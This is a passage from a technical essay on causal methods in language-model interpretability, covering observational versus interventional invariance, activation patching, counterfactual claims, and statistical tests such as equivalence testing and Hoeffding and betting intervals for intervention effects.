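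Interventions gave mixed results. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Ding and Zhang changed the activation only along the direction they had found, and accuracy moved by no more than 2.5 percentage points. But when they removed a direction in the same model, they eliminated 96% of the difference between its next-word predictions for a question and for its causal reverse, while removing a random direction had no clear effect. So the direction influences the output, at least on the 30 pairs they tested, even though changing it isn't enough to flip an answer. Whole-state patching, which replaces the entire activation vector at one location, corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. That is weak evidence about the direction itself, because the patch also replaces everything else in the vector.

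This probe's stability is also less impressive than it first looks. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their original labels were partly confounded with question format, which can stay correlated with the answer when all the prompts come from one set of templates. Probes fitted on one of five templates averaged only 67% accuracy on the others.

### Do features found by intervention predict better?

The studies so far start with prediction and look for an effect. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, went the other way. They took features that interventions had shown to matter on ordinary prompts, and asked whether these predict a model's behaviour on changed prompts better than other features do. The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and they predicted whether its answers would be correct. They used five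 tasks and changed the prompts for each in two ways:

- Names: the model has to give the name that a sentence doesn't repeat. The changes were to use Chinese names and to reword the question.
- Prices: the model says whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The changes were a different currency symbol and added typos.
- Cities: the model gives the country of a city after seeing examples. The changes were a Japanese template and examples that all come from one country.
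- Multiple choice: the model answers exam questions from a benchmark called MMLU. The changes were to relabel the options "Alfa", "Bravo" and so on, and to add a fifth option that reads "The correct answer is A".
- Harry Potter: the model has to pretend not to know the books when a user asks where a passage comes from. The changes were longer passages and a reworded question.

For each task, they began with a simple causal model from earlier research. For example, the model for the names task has an intermediate variable for whether the answer is the first or second name. They used DAS to find where Llama stores this variable, then used two new methods to predict whether Llama's answers were correct.

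Counterfactual simulation takes the variable's value from the new prompt and patches it into runs on several prompts that the model got right. If the outputs change as the causal model implies, the method predicts that the model will answer the new prompt correctly. Value probing trains a classifier to read the variable's value, with no patching at this stage, and uses the classifier's confidence to predict whether the answer will be correct, on the theory that the model is more likely to be wrong when the activation is far from its usual values.

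Huang and colleagues compared these with the probability the model assigns to its own output, and with ordinary probes trained to predict correctness. Different probes read the last token of the prompt, "background" locations outside the causal model, or the causal variable itself. The table gives the AUC-ROC on the changed prompts.

| Task and change | Output probability | Probe: background | Probe: last token | Probe: causal variable | Value probing |
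|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names: Chinese names | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Names: reworded | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Prices: currency | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Prices: typos | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Cities: Japanese template | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Cities: one-country examples | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| Multiple choice: new labels | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
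| Multiple choice: fifth option | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Harry Potter: longer passage | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Harry Potter: reworded | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

By Huang and colleagues' count, counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. It scored 0.997 with Chinese names, 0.94 and 0.93 on the two changes to the cities task, 0.86 with a different currency, 0.81 with the fifth option and 0.77 on the reworded Harry Potter question. With longer Harry Potter passages it scored 0.86, less than the 0.93 from the probability of the answer words alone.

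The three probes are the most useful comparison here because they differ only in what they read. On the original prompts, the probe on the causal variable was no better than the probe on the last token in four of the five tasks. Both scored 0.955 on prices and 0.895 on cities, for example. A researcher with only these prompts would have had no reason to prefer either probe. When the prompts changed, the probe on the causal variable did better on both tasks.

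In the multiple-choice and Harry Potter tasks, the causal variable is at the last token, so the causal-variable probe and the last-token probe read much the same activations and get similar scores. Averaged over the other six changes, the causal-variable probe scored 0.81, clearly higher than the 0.70 at the last token and 0.68 at background locations. However, the background probe scored higher than the causal-variable probe on the reworded names task.

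Another experiment on the cities task suggests that causal features help more when the change is larger. Huang and colleagues varied the country the examples came from. The model was right 89% of the time on examples from Vietnam and 72% of the time on examples from Suriname. From Vietnam to Suriname, the AUC-ROC of output probability fell from 0.90 to 0.69, while that of counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93.

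Huang and colleagues provide the best evidence that activations with a causal role predict robustly, and they varied the prompt sets more thoroughly than the other studies did. But their results are limited as evidence about observational invariance. Counterfactual simulation requires an intervention for every prompt it assesses, so its success is mostly evidence that intervention effects are informative. AUC-ROC measures only ranking, so it can stay high while the relation between the activation and the outcome shifts. Huang and colleagues also chose layers partly by how well each one predicted correctness, so they didn't select the causal features on causal grounds alone.

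Another test uses arithmetic. Language models that can solve "44 + 22" often fail on "forty-four plus twenty-two". De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 problems in numerals and in English, Spanish and Italian words (*Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*). Median accuracy was 87% in numerals, 36% in English, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian.

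They wanted to know whether a model succeeds on a worded problem when it uses the same circuit as it does for problems in numerals. A circuit is the subset of a network's components that carries out a task. They found the circuit with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each unit. They took the 1% of units with the largest estimated effects on problems in numerals, then added up those units' effects on each worded problem to measure how much the model was using the circuit.

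Models used the circuit more on the worded problems they got right. The median correlation between use and correctness was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian, and the correlation was significant in most models. When de Varda and colleagues ran the patches instead of estimating their effects, the correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and much larger than for random units.

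These correlations are modest, and low use of the circuit is more informative than high use. When a model barely used the numeric circuit, it almost always got the worded problem wrong. With heavy use it was more likely to be right but still often failed, presumably because something else went wrong.

de Varda and colleagues also trained two probes to predict correctness from Llama-3.1-8B's activations on problems in numerals, where the probes reached an AUC-ROC of 0.93 and 0.92. On worded problems neither probe explained more of the variation in correctness than use of the circuit did, even though measuring the circuit requires no information about which answers are right. But the model's uncertainty about its next word was about as good a predictor in English and clearly better in Spanish and Italian. So although this study did vary the prompt sets, and did find that a causal measure carries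 over, it doesn't show that causal measures are the best predictors available.

There is also evidence for purely observational methods. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, studied small transformers that classify brackets as balanced or unbalanced, in a task with an ambiguous rule. They found that observational tools could predict how the models would behave on inputs unlike the training data. This is a fair objection to the view that only interventions are informative. But predicting what a model will do is easier than explaining why, because an activation can reliably predict behavior without causing it.

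### Why the inference works better one way

If a network uses an activation, part of the relation between that activation and the output is built into the weights, which stay the same when the prompts change. If the network doesn't use it, the relation depends on which features occur together in the prompts, or on the activation being a copy of something the network does use. So it makes sense that activations with a causal role tend to predict the output more reliably when the prompts change.

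Activations that matter aren't always stable predictors. In the variant of the toy network where Y = 2·h1·h2, when h1 is 1, the average score is 2 in prompt sets A and B but 1 in set C, so h1 fails observational invariance even though the network uses it. Huang and colleagues found a real example in Llama's earlier layers, where some activations strongly affected the output but predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that the model computes these activations easily whether or not it gets the answer right.

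The reverse inference, from stable prediction to mattering, is weaker because so many activations predict the output without being used. Suppose 1,000 activations predict a behaviour on the original prompts, and the network uses 20 of them. When the prompts change, 80% of the used activations and 10% of the unused ones keep predicting the behaviour, so 16 used and 98 unused activations pass the test. Passing raises the chance that an activation matters from 2% to 14%, but the network still doesn't use most of the activations that pass.

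The real figures depend on how thoroughly the new prompts separate features that used to go together. Huang and colleagues report that many features in Llama predicted correctness on the original prompts, but very few still did on the changed ones, and those few coincided with the features that affect the output. When prompts separate features that well, stable prediction is an efficient way to decide which activations to test. Researchers still have to run the intervention, because stable prediction can't distinguish an activation the model uses from an unused copy.

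## What does access to a network's internals add?

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) can use only the variation in the data. Researchers who study a trained network have far more control. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe their position as almost the opposite of that in most causal research. They know the causal model exactly, down to each parameter, can run long chains of interventions quickly, and can read every variable at once. But the model has an enormous number of parameters, most of which have no obvious meaning.

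### What replaces ICP's assumptions

ICP assumes that the equation for the target is the same in every environment, which researchers usually can't verify. A trained network's weights don't change between prompts, so the function that turns its activations into an output is the same in every prompt set. McGrath and colleagues treat the network as the causal model, with the input as the only outside condition. ICP's assumptions about the error term also become unnecessary when we include all the activations, because together they fully determine the output.

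ICP also has trouble with hidden common causes, and a network's input is a common cause of all its activations and its output. A researcher can deal with this by replacing the function that computes an activation with a constant. The activation then no longer depends on the input, though the rest of the network still does. To test the activation that predicts refusal only because it tracks a request's length, a researcher can keep a short harmful request unchanged and set the activation to its value on long requests. If the model refuses just as firmly, the activation's relation to refusal on that prompt came from the input.

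ICP also needs environments that disturb the right variables. Prompt sets A and B did not, so ICP returned nothing for the toy network (Y = 2·h1). With access to the internals, the researcher can choose which activation to change. In every input in set A, h1 and h2 are either both 1 or both 0, so rerunning one input of each kind with h2 changed is enough to show that h2 has no effect anywhere in the set. The same test can show that h3, a copy of h1, is unused, which no choice of prompts could show.

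ICP is also limited to the variables someone has measured. In a network, researchers can record every intermediate value, including how later layers respond to an intervention. McGrath and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, on 1,209 factual prompts such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner plays. They replaced one layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured the change in the logit of the model's preferred answer. The change was often smaller than the layer's own contribution to that logit.

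The recordings showed that other layers were compensating, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late layers that normally lower the preferred answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

Finally, Peters and colleagues observe each unit in only one environment, so they have to compare groups of units. A researcher with a network can run the same input with and without the change. McGrath and colleagues define the total effect on a single prompt x, which in the notation used here is

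Y(x, H := h′) − Y(x).

The second term is the score from an ordinary run, so the researcher gets a separate effect for each prompt. The researcher can then see whether an average effect of 1 comes from an effect of 1 on every prompt or from 2 on half of them and 0 on the rest.

### What access doesn't supply

A researcher who can set any variable in a network still has to choose which ones to set. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers because they had no settled way to group neurons into meaningful units, though they thought layers were probably too coarse. Single neurons can also be the wrong choice, because the features researchers care about are often spread over overlapping sets of neurons (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025, *Causal Abstraction*).

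Suppose two neurons have values n1 and n2, and later layers use their sum for one purpose and their difference for another. Changing n1 alone changes both quantities. To raise the sum by 2 and leave the difference alone, a researcher has to add 1 to each neuron. Geiger and colleagues extend the standard theory of interventions to cover edits like this. But the researcher still has to discover that later layers use the sum and the difference, because any other pair of independent combinations would describe the two neurons equally well.

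Access to a network's internals doesn't guarantee that interventions use realistic values. A researcher can set an activation to a value that the network never produces, or to one that is ordinary on its own but never occurs with the other activations on that prompt.

The choice of prompts is a separate problem. Joshi and colleagues note that an intervention that changes refusal on the tested prompts may not do so on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. A researcher can measure the effect exactly on each tested prompt, but those prompts may still be unrepresentative.

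Researchers also have to choose an output score. Suppose ablating a component reduces the logit difference between the right and wrong answers from 5 to 3 on every prompt. The effect is −2 if the score is the logit difference, but zero if it is accuracy, because the right answer still has the higher logit on every prompt. A researcher who reports only accuracy will miss the component's contribution to the answer.

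### Why the whole state tells us nothing new

One kind of invariance has no value as evidence because fixed weights guarantee it. The model that McGrath and colleagues studied computes the logits for the next word by rescaling the final layer's activation vector at the last position and multiplying the result by a fixed matrix. Two prompts with the same final vector therefore get the same logits, whichever prompt sets they come from.

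The full final state is therefore observationally invariant for any score that depends on the logits in the same way for every prompt. Interventions on it are just as predictable, because copying the whole vector from another prompt always produces the other prompt's logits. The toy network has only two activations, so {h1, h2} is its full state, which is why the pair passed ICP's test for every combination of prompt sets.

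Geiger and colleagues write that, in an obvious sense, we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. They ask when a simpler account is faithful to those facts. A simpler account has to leave something out. For example, a researcher might claim that one attention head matters, or that a single direction stores which of two names is the answer. Such a claim can fail on a new prompt set that changes the parts of the network it leaves out. Those parts then act like ICP's hidden variables, even though the researcher could have recorded them.

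### Is a stable effect stronger evidence?

Interventional evidence is stronger than observational evidence for showing whether an activation affects the output. But an activation can have a stable effect on the output without being a stable predictor of it, so interventional invariance is not a stricter version of observational invariance. Two variants of the toy network show this.

In the additive variant, the output uses both activations:

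Y = 2·h1 + h2.

In the gated variant, the output uses h1 only when a gate g is open:

Y = 2·h1·g.

The gate g is 1 when open and 0 when closed. The network computes g from the input separately from h1, so setting h1 doesn't change it. For example, g could be an activation that is 1 when the prompt is in English. Suppose the gate is open on every prompt in one set, while in another set h1 is 1 on a quarter of the prompts and the gate is open on exactly those.

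| Variant | Prompt set | Observed difference in mean Y between h1 = 1 and h1 = 0 | Average effect of moving h1 from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | A (h2 always equals h1) | 3 | 2 |
| Additive | C (h1 and h2 independent) | 2 | 2 |
| Gated | Gate open on every prompt | 2 | 2 |
| Gated | Gate open on a quarter of prompts | 2 | 0.5 |

In the additive variant, h1 has the same effect everywhere but isn't observationally invariant. In set A, h2 always accompanies h1, so the observed difference includes the 1 that h2 adds. Peters and colleagues warn that an incomplete set of direct causes may not be invariant, and h1 alone is such a set. The pair {h1, h2} is invariant, and ICP would return both activations from sets A and C. So if a single activation isn't observationally invariant, that may mean only that the prediction leaves out another cause.

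As with the earlier Y = 2·h1·h2, the observed relation in the gated variant stays the same while the average effect changes. In the second set, setting h1 to 1 on a prompt where it would normally be 0 has no effect, because the gate is closed on all such prompts. The observed data don't show this, because h1 is never 1 while the gate is closed.

### What an unstable effect means

The gate is an effect modifier, a feature of the input that changes how large an intervention's effect is. The average effect in the gated variant is

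2 × (share of prompts on which the gate is open).

If the researcher sorts the prompts by g, they find an effect of 2 on open-gate prompts and 0 on closed-gate prompts in both sets. This explains the instability, and it lets the researcher predict an average effect of 1.2 on a new set where the gate is open on 60% of prompts. Causal researchers use the term transportability for the question of when an effect found in one setting applies in another, after allowing for their differences. Joshi and colleagues think that interpretability research has largely not adopted the tools developed to answer it.

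The fall from 2 to 0.5 refutes the claim that setting h1 adds 2 to the score on any prompt, but not the claim that h1 is a cause. h1 affects the output in both prompt sets, but on fewer prompts in the second. The researcher should replace the refuted claim with the narrower one that setting h1 adds 2 when the gate is open. This change is useful only if the researcher can identify the gate independently, for instance by reading g and predicting the effect on new prompts. Otherwise, one could protect any explanation by adding an exception each time it fails.

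Averages can also hide an effect completely. Suppose setting an activation raises the score by 2 on half of the prompts and lowers it by 2 on the other half. The average effect is zero in every prompt set with this mix, as it would be for an activation the network doesn't use. The researcher can tell the two cases apart by looking at the effects on individual prompts.

Whether an effect is stable can also depend on the output score. In the additive variant, moving h1 from 0 to 1 always adds 2 to Y. But suppose the model gives a certain answer whenever Y is at least 1, and the score is how often it gives that answer. Moving h1 from 0 to 1 then changes the answer when h2 is 0, because Y goes from 0 to 2, but not when h2 is 1, because Y goes from 1 to 3. So h2 is an effect modifier for this score, though not for Y. The average effect on the score is 0.5 in sets A and C, where h2 is 0 on half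 of the prompts, and 0.2 in set B, where h2 is 0 on a fifth of them, even though the network's computation is the same in all three sets.

The philosopher James Woodward separates two properties that are easy to confuse here. In *Law and Explanation in Biology*, he argues that explanatory generalisations are distinguished by invariance, meaning roughly that they continue to hold under interventions. In the original toy network, "Y is twice h1" still holds when someone sets h1, but "Y is twice h2" holds throughout sets A and B and fails as soon as someone sets h2. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, uses "stability" for whether a causal relationship continues to hold when background conditions change. In a later blog post, *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, he treats stability as another variety of invariance and adds that it comes in degrees, whereas something either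 is a cause or isn't. Shooting someone through the heart would kill them under almost any conditions. A piece of paper dropped from a tall building would have landed in a different spot if the wind had been slightly different, but dropping it is still a cause of where it landed. Woodward thinks we have good reason to prefer stable relationships, because they carry over to new situations.

### Can researchers check counterfactual claims?

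Observation and intervention are the first two of three levels of causal question in a hierarchy named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes the levels as seeing, doing and imagining:

- Association (seeing): what does one variable suggest about another? For example, what does a symptom suggest about a disease?
- Intervention (doing): what happens if someone sets a variable? For example, will taking aspirin cure my headache?
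- Counterfactual (imagining): given what actually happened, what would have happened if a variable had been different? For example, I took aspirin and my headache went away, but would it have gone away anyway?

*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026) explains that knowledge at one level is enough to answer questions at the levels below it, but generally not at the levels above. Suppose that half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm everyone who would otherwise have recovered. A perfect randomised trial would find the same recovery rates in either case. To tell which is true, we would need to see the same patient both with and without the drug. Peters and colleagues note that their data have the same limitation, since they observe each unit's outcome in only one environment.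 ICP works without this information, but we would need it to answer counterfactual questions.

Joshi and colleagues apply the hierarchy to interpretability. They argue that claims about what a model would have output for the same prompt under a different, unobserved intervention "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". In one of their examples, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". What would it have output if its layer-5 activation had taken the value it has for "The Colosseum is in"? They give Pearl's standard recipe for answering such questions:

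1. Abduction: use what happened to infer the hidden factors behind this particular run.
2. Action: set the layer-5 activation to its Colosseum value.
3. Prediction: work out the new output while keeping those hidden factors the same.

In their view, ordinary patching carries out only the second step, because it lacks the structural model that the other two require.

This is hard to accept for a question about activations in a deterministic network, because the prompt is the only outside factor and the researcher already has it. Abduction therefore has nothing left to infer. The network's later layers are the structural model, and running them carries out the prediction step. The output of the patched run is therefore what the model would have output if its activations had been the patched ones. The ambiguity in the drug trial can't arise, because the researcher can run the same prompt with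 and without the patch.

Language models often pick words at random according to the predicted probabilities. Researchers can easily handle this by comparing the logits before any word is picked, or by saving the random numbers and reusing them. McGrath and colleagues suggest treating sources of noise as extra inputs to the causal model.

Joshi and colleagues come close to conceding the point. They list as an open question when patching coincides with counterfactual reasoning in transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They also argue, correctly, that a counterfactual claim has to specify what stays fixed. After ablating a layer, a researcher can let later layers respond, which gives the total effect, or hold them at their original values, which gives the direct effect. When later layers compensate, the total effect may be small even though the direct effect is large.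 Both measurements are exact, but the total effect shows whether the output would have been different without the layer, while the direct effect is closer to what we mean by the layer's own contribution. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the ablated layer or the layers that compensate for it should count as responsible for the output.

The argument of Joshi and colleagues is much stronger for counterfactuals about concepts, such as whether the model would have refused if it hadn't recognised the request as harmful. Answering this question requires an edit that removes the recognition of harm and leaves everything else alone. Joshi and colleagues give the example of data in which sentiment and topic always change together. If all the positive reviews are about restaurants and all the negative ones are about films, an edit learned from these reviews may change sentiment and topic together.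 Rerunning the model shows exactly what the edit does, but not whether the change in output came from sentiment. A researcher could also try to remove a concept by setting a direction to zero, copying its value from another prompt or rewriting the prompt. If these methods give different outputs, the reruns alone can't show which one answers the question.

Some concepts belong to the situation behind the prompt. Whether the model would have refused had the user been a doctor, for example, depends on what that user would have typed as a doctor. The process that produced the prompt is outside the network, and we see only one prompt from it, so we need abduction, as in the drug trial.

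Joshi and colleagues also surveyed 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. This is a rough estimate, because language models rated the claims and people checked only part of the data against the original papers. Joshi and colleagues classify phrases like "the circuit", when they describe a patching result, as counterfactual claims. But "the" implies that no other circuit would do, and according to the paper's own appendix, this kind of gap isn't a mismatch between levels. The evidence is of the right kind but doesn't rule out other circuits, so the remedy is to run interventions on those candidates too.

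## How is the stability of an intervention effect tested?

Interventional invariance requires an intervention to have the same average effect in every prompt set. Researchers can run only a sample of prompts from each set, so the measured averages will differ a little even when the true effects are equal. They therefore have to decide how large a difference would count against invariance, and run enough prompts to detect it.

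### The procedure

Suppose a researcher thinks that a language model's refusals depend on one direction in its activations. If so, removing this direction should make the model refuse harmful requests less often. The researcher expects the drop to be about the same for short and long requests, in English and in Spanish. Testing this takes six steps:

1. State the claim in numbers. For example, removing the direction lowers the probability of refusal by at least 0.3 in every prompt set, and the effects in any two sets differ by less than 0.1.
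2. Fix the prompt sets before looking at any results on them. Here there are four, one for each combination of length and language.
3. Fix the interventions and the output score. If the researcher replaces the activation along the direction with its mean, all four sets need the same mean. Recomputing it for each set would make the interventions different.
4. Estimate the average effect in each set, with an interval around it.
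5. Compare the sets, using the difference chosen in step 1.
6. Report how much the effect varies between prompts within each set.

The order matters because researchers often find a direction by trying many and keeping the one with the largest effect. Part of that effect is due to chance and won't recur on new prompts. Researchers who pick the prompt sets after seeing the results can also unintentionally leave out the ones on which the explanation fails.

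Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, took these precautions in a study of sign errors, in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus in otherwise correct mathematics. They used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, the activation direction and the pass marks, and recorded these choices under version control before scoring 2,253 new cases. Of 29 preregistered checks, 23 passed, and they reported the six that failed. Subtracting the direction flipped between 4% and 93% of the wrong signs, depending on the model and the task. That range is wide enough to show, even without a careful comparison, that the effect varies. The later steps matter more when the measured effects are close together.

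### What the prompt sets should vary

A stable effect is good evidence only if the prompt sets differ in ways that could have changed it, such as wording, topic, language or the position of the right answer.

*Compared to What?* (2026) points out that changing a prompt's meaning also changes its wording. For instance, a researcher could change a patient's gender in a medical question with a name, a pronoun or an explicit statement, and the model might respond differently to each. One remedy is to express the change in several ways and check that the effect is the same.

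In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built this kind of variation into a benchmark for interpretability methods. They put each pair of numbers in the arithmetic task into six prompt templates, and their private test set for the names task uses names and objects that aren't in the public data.

Nobody can test every template, because people can word the same task in countless ways, as Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) note in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. A thousand prompts from five templates sample many names and objects but only five wordings. The researcher should either limit the claim to those five templates or use many more templates with fewer prompts from each.

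The most important features to vary are those that usually occur together. In multiple-choice questions, for example, the third option is nearly always labelled C. If patching an activation from another prompt changes the model's answer from B to C, the activation might carry either the answer's position or its letter. Mueller and colleagues separate the two by changing the letters as well as the position. Suppose the original prompt labels its options A to D, while the other prompt labels them W to Z and its correct answer is Y, the third option. The patched model should answer C if the activation carries the position and Y if it carries the letter.

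The refusal researcher needs all four combinations of length and language for the same reason. If every Spanish request were long, a weaker effect in Spanish might be due to length.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

The usual statistical test assumes that two effects are equal and checks for evidence that they differ. A small study will often find no such evidence even when the effects differ.

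Suppose the effect of removing the refusal direction has a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts. A researcher tests 25 short requests and 25 long ones, and measures average effects of 0.60 and 0.45. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −0.04 to 0.34. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a difference more than three times as large as the 0.1 the researcher was willing to allow. Another researcher tests 2,500 requests of each kind and finds a difference of 0.03, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.05. This difference is significant but far too small to matter for the claim. The usual significance test would therefore lead the first researcher to report a stable effect and the second to report an unstable one, even though the second has much better evidence of stability.

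An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as some margin, and checks whether the data rule this out, as *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) describes the standard version, which uses two one-sided tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and the other to rule out a difference below minus the margin. Each has an error rate of 5%, so both succeed if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. With a margin of 0.1, the study of 2,500 requests passes and the study of 25 does not.

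Researchers should base the margin on how the result will be used and set it before seeing the data. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which tests whether further training changes a model's accuracy, fixed a margin of five percentage points before its confirmatory run produced any data. If researchers choose the margin afterwards, they can always find one wide enough to pass. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) warns that calculating the margin from the observed data invalidates the test.

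The main objection to equivalence testing is that margins are hard to justify. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) argues that a formal guarantee is worth less if nobody can defend the margin it depends on, and questions whether researchers should treat equivalence as a testing problem at all. This is a problem in interpretability because it's often unclear what anyone will use an explanation for. Researchers can reduce it by publishing the interval for the difference, so that readers can apply their own margins.

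*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) shows how to assess equivalence honestly when no margin was set in advance. It reports the smallest margin that each result would have passed. It calls these figures "exclusion bounds", meaning that the data rule out any larger difference, and doesn't present them as proof of equivalence. It treats one replication as inconclusive because the bound was so wide.

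### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Asiaee's framework, Certified Interventional Fidelity, covers the estimation step. In symbols, his average over inputs and interventions is

θ = E[S(X, I)],

where X is the input, I is the intervention, and S is a score between 0 and 1. The researcher has to state the distributions of X and I. For a stability test, the researcher would estimate a separate θ for each prompt set and keep the distribution of I the same.

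If the researcher fixes the number of tests n in advance, a result called Hoeffding's bound gives an interval around the measured average. To get within ε of the true average, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the researcher needs

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is 3.689/0.005, or 738 tests after rounding up. If four prompt sets split the 5% error rate equally, each has δ = 0.0125 and needs 1,016 tests. The probability that all four intervals are correct is then at least 95%.

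That many tests may still be too few to compare the sets. If each average is uncertain by 0.05, the difference between two of them is uncertain by 0.1. With a margin of 0.1, two sets could pass only if their measured averages were identical. Halving ε to 0.025 leaves some room, but n is proportional to 1/ε², so each set then needs 4,061 tests. The refusal example needs about four times as many, because a change in probability can range from −1 to 1, and doubling the range of the score quadruples n.

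These numbers are high because Hoeffding's bound allows for the worst case, in which every score is at one end of the range or the other. If the researcher knows that the standard deviation is about 0.4, then by ordinary large-sample formulas about 350 prompts per set are enough to measure one difference to within 0.05 with 90% confidence. Asiaee accepts such formulas when n is large and fixed in advance, but they are approximations, whereas Hoeffding's bound holds for any sample size.

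Searching through many components also increases the number of tests needed. If a researcher measures all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small and reports the best, each head needs 1,732 tests instead of 738 for all 144 intervals to hold at once. The researcher could instead choose a head on one sample and measure it again on another, as Agarwal and colleagues did with their direction.

### Checking results along the way

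Researchers often check results while an experiment is running and stop when the results seem clear. This invalidates an ordinary confidence interval, because each check is another chance for random variation to look convincing. Asiaee addresses this with an interval that stays valid however often the researcher checks.

The simplest version spreads the 5% error rate, δ, over every possible stopping point, allowing an error rate of 6δ/(π²n²) at the nth test. These allowances add up to δ even if the experiment never ends. But a researcher who wants to be free to stop at any time needs 4,172 tests to get within 0.05, compared with 738 if the number of tests is fixed in advance.

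In a tighter version, an imaginary gambler for each possible value of the true average bets on whether the next score will be above or below that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and there is at most a 5% chance that the gambler's money ever grows 20-fold. The interval contains the values whose gamblers have not reached 20 times their starting money. It narrows quickly when the scores vary little, whereas Hoeffding's bound doesn't account for how much they vary.

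Asiaee checked the method with 500 experiments, looking at the interval after every ten tests and stopping as soon as it excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals still contained the true average 96.6% of the time.

A researcher who is looking for failures chooses tests that are not typical, which biases the average score. Suppose 10% of interventions are of a kind that scores 0.2 and the rest score 0.9, for a true average of 0.83. A researcher who suspects the first kind and uses it in half of the tests will measure an average of 0.55. Asiaee corrects this by weighting each score by the intervention's probability in the original distribution divided by the probability with which the researcher chose it. The weights here are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the weighted average is 0.83. To keep any weight from becoming huge, the researcher always draws a fixed share of the interventions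 from the original distribution.

This guarantee covers a search for interventions that fail, but it assumes that the prompts are drawn at random from their distribution. Someone who searches for troublesome prompts would have to record how likely each prompt was to be chosen and weight the prompts too. In Asiaee's own comparison, sampling that learned from earlier failures took more tests than random sampling. It took a median of 118 tests, compared with 88, to show that one simplified network's agreement with the original was below 70%, and 3,800, compared with 1,217, to show that another's was above 90%.

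### Results on an image classifier and GPT-2 small

Asiaee applied the framework to simplified versions of a network that classifies MNIST handwritten digits, and to circuits for the names task in GPT-2 small. For the classifier, the score is again how often the original and simplified networks agree after matching swaps. For GPT-2, it is recovery, the share of the lost logit difference that returns when the researcher runs a corrupted prompt and restores some heads' original activations. The table shows how many tests each kind of interval needed to establish a minimum score. Both kinds of interval allow repeated checking. In the classifier tests, each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped.

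| What was tested | Measured average | Minimum to establish | Tests, Hoeffding | Tests, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, all 512 units kept | 1.000 | 0.95 | 4,172 | 125 |
| Classifier, 256 units kept | 0.990 | 0.95 | 6,888 | 252 |
| Classifier, 128 units kept | 0.917 | 0.90 | more than 10,000 | 4,725 |
| GPT-2 small, 13 heads restored | 0.972 | 0.95 | more than 2,000 | 357 |
| GPT-2 small, 3 heads restored | 0.964 | 0.95 | more than 2,000 | 840 |

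With the betting method, a few hundred runs are often enough, as long as the true average isn't too close to the minimum.

The choice of interventions mattered more than the choice of interval. At a 50% swap chance, no simplified classifier exceeded the 69% agreement already mentioned. The choice of score also began to matter at 50%. Three scores gave overlapping intervals at swap chances of 20% or less. At 50%, fidelity was 0.67 when Asiaee counted matching predictions and 0.58 when he compared predicted probabilities, and the intervals no longer overlapped. He recommends reporting results for both weak and strong interventions. In a stability test, two prompt sets might therefore agree under weak interventions and differ under strong ones.

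The GPT-2 results establish the average recovery precisely for one distribution of prompts, but they aren't evidence that it would be the same for another. Testing that would require repeating the measurement on the other distribution.

### What clipping hides

The recovery score in the GPT-2 experiment is

(patched score − corrupted score) / (original score − corrupted score).

The score is 0 if patching restores nothing and 1 if it restores everything. It can be negative if patching pushes the output further in the wrong direction, or above 1 if patching overshoots. Asiaee changes negative scores to 0 and scores above 1 to 1, because Hoeffding's bound and the betting method both require scores with a known range.

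Clipping can make very different effects look the same. In each of these three prompt sets, half the prompts have one recovery value and half have another:

| Prompt set | Recovery on each half | True average | Clipped average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reversed | 1 and −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Overshooting | 2 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A researcher who saw only the clipped averages would report a perfectly stable effect. Clipping can also make an average effect of zero look positive. If recovery is 0.3 on half the prompts and −0.3 on the other half, the clipped average is 0.15.

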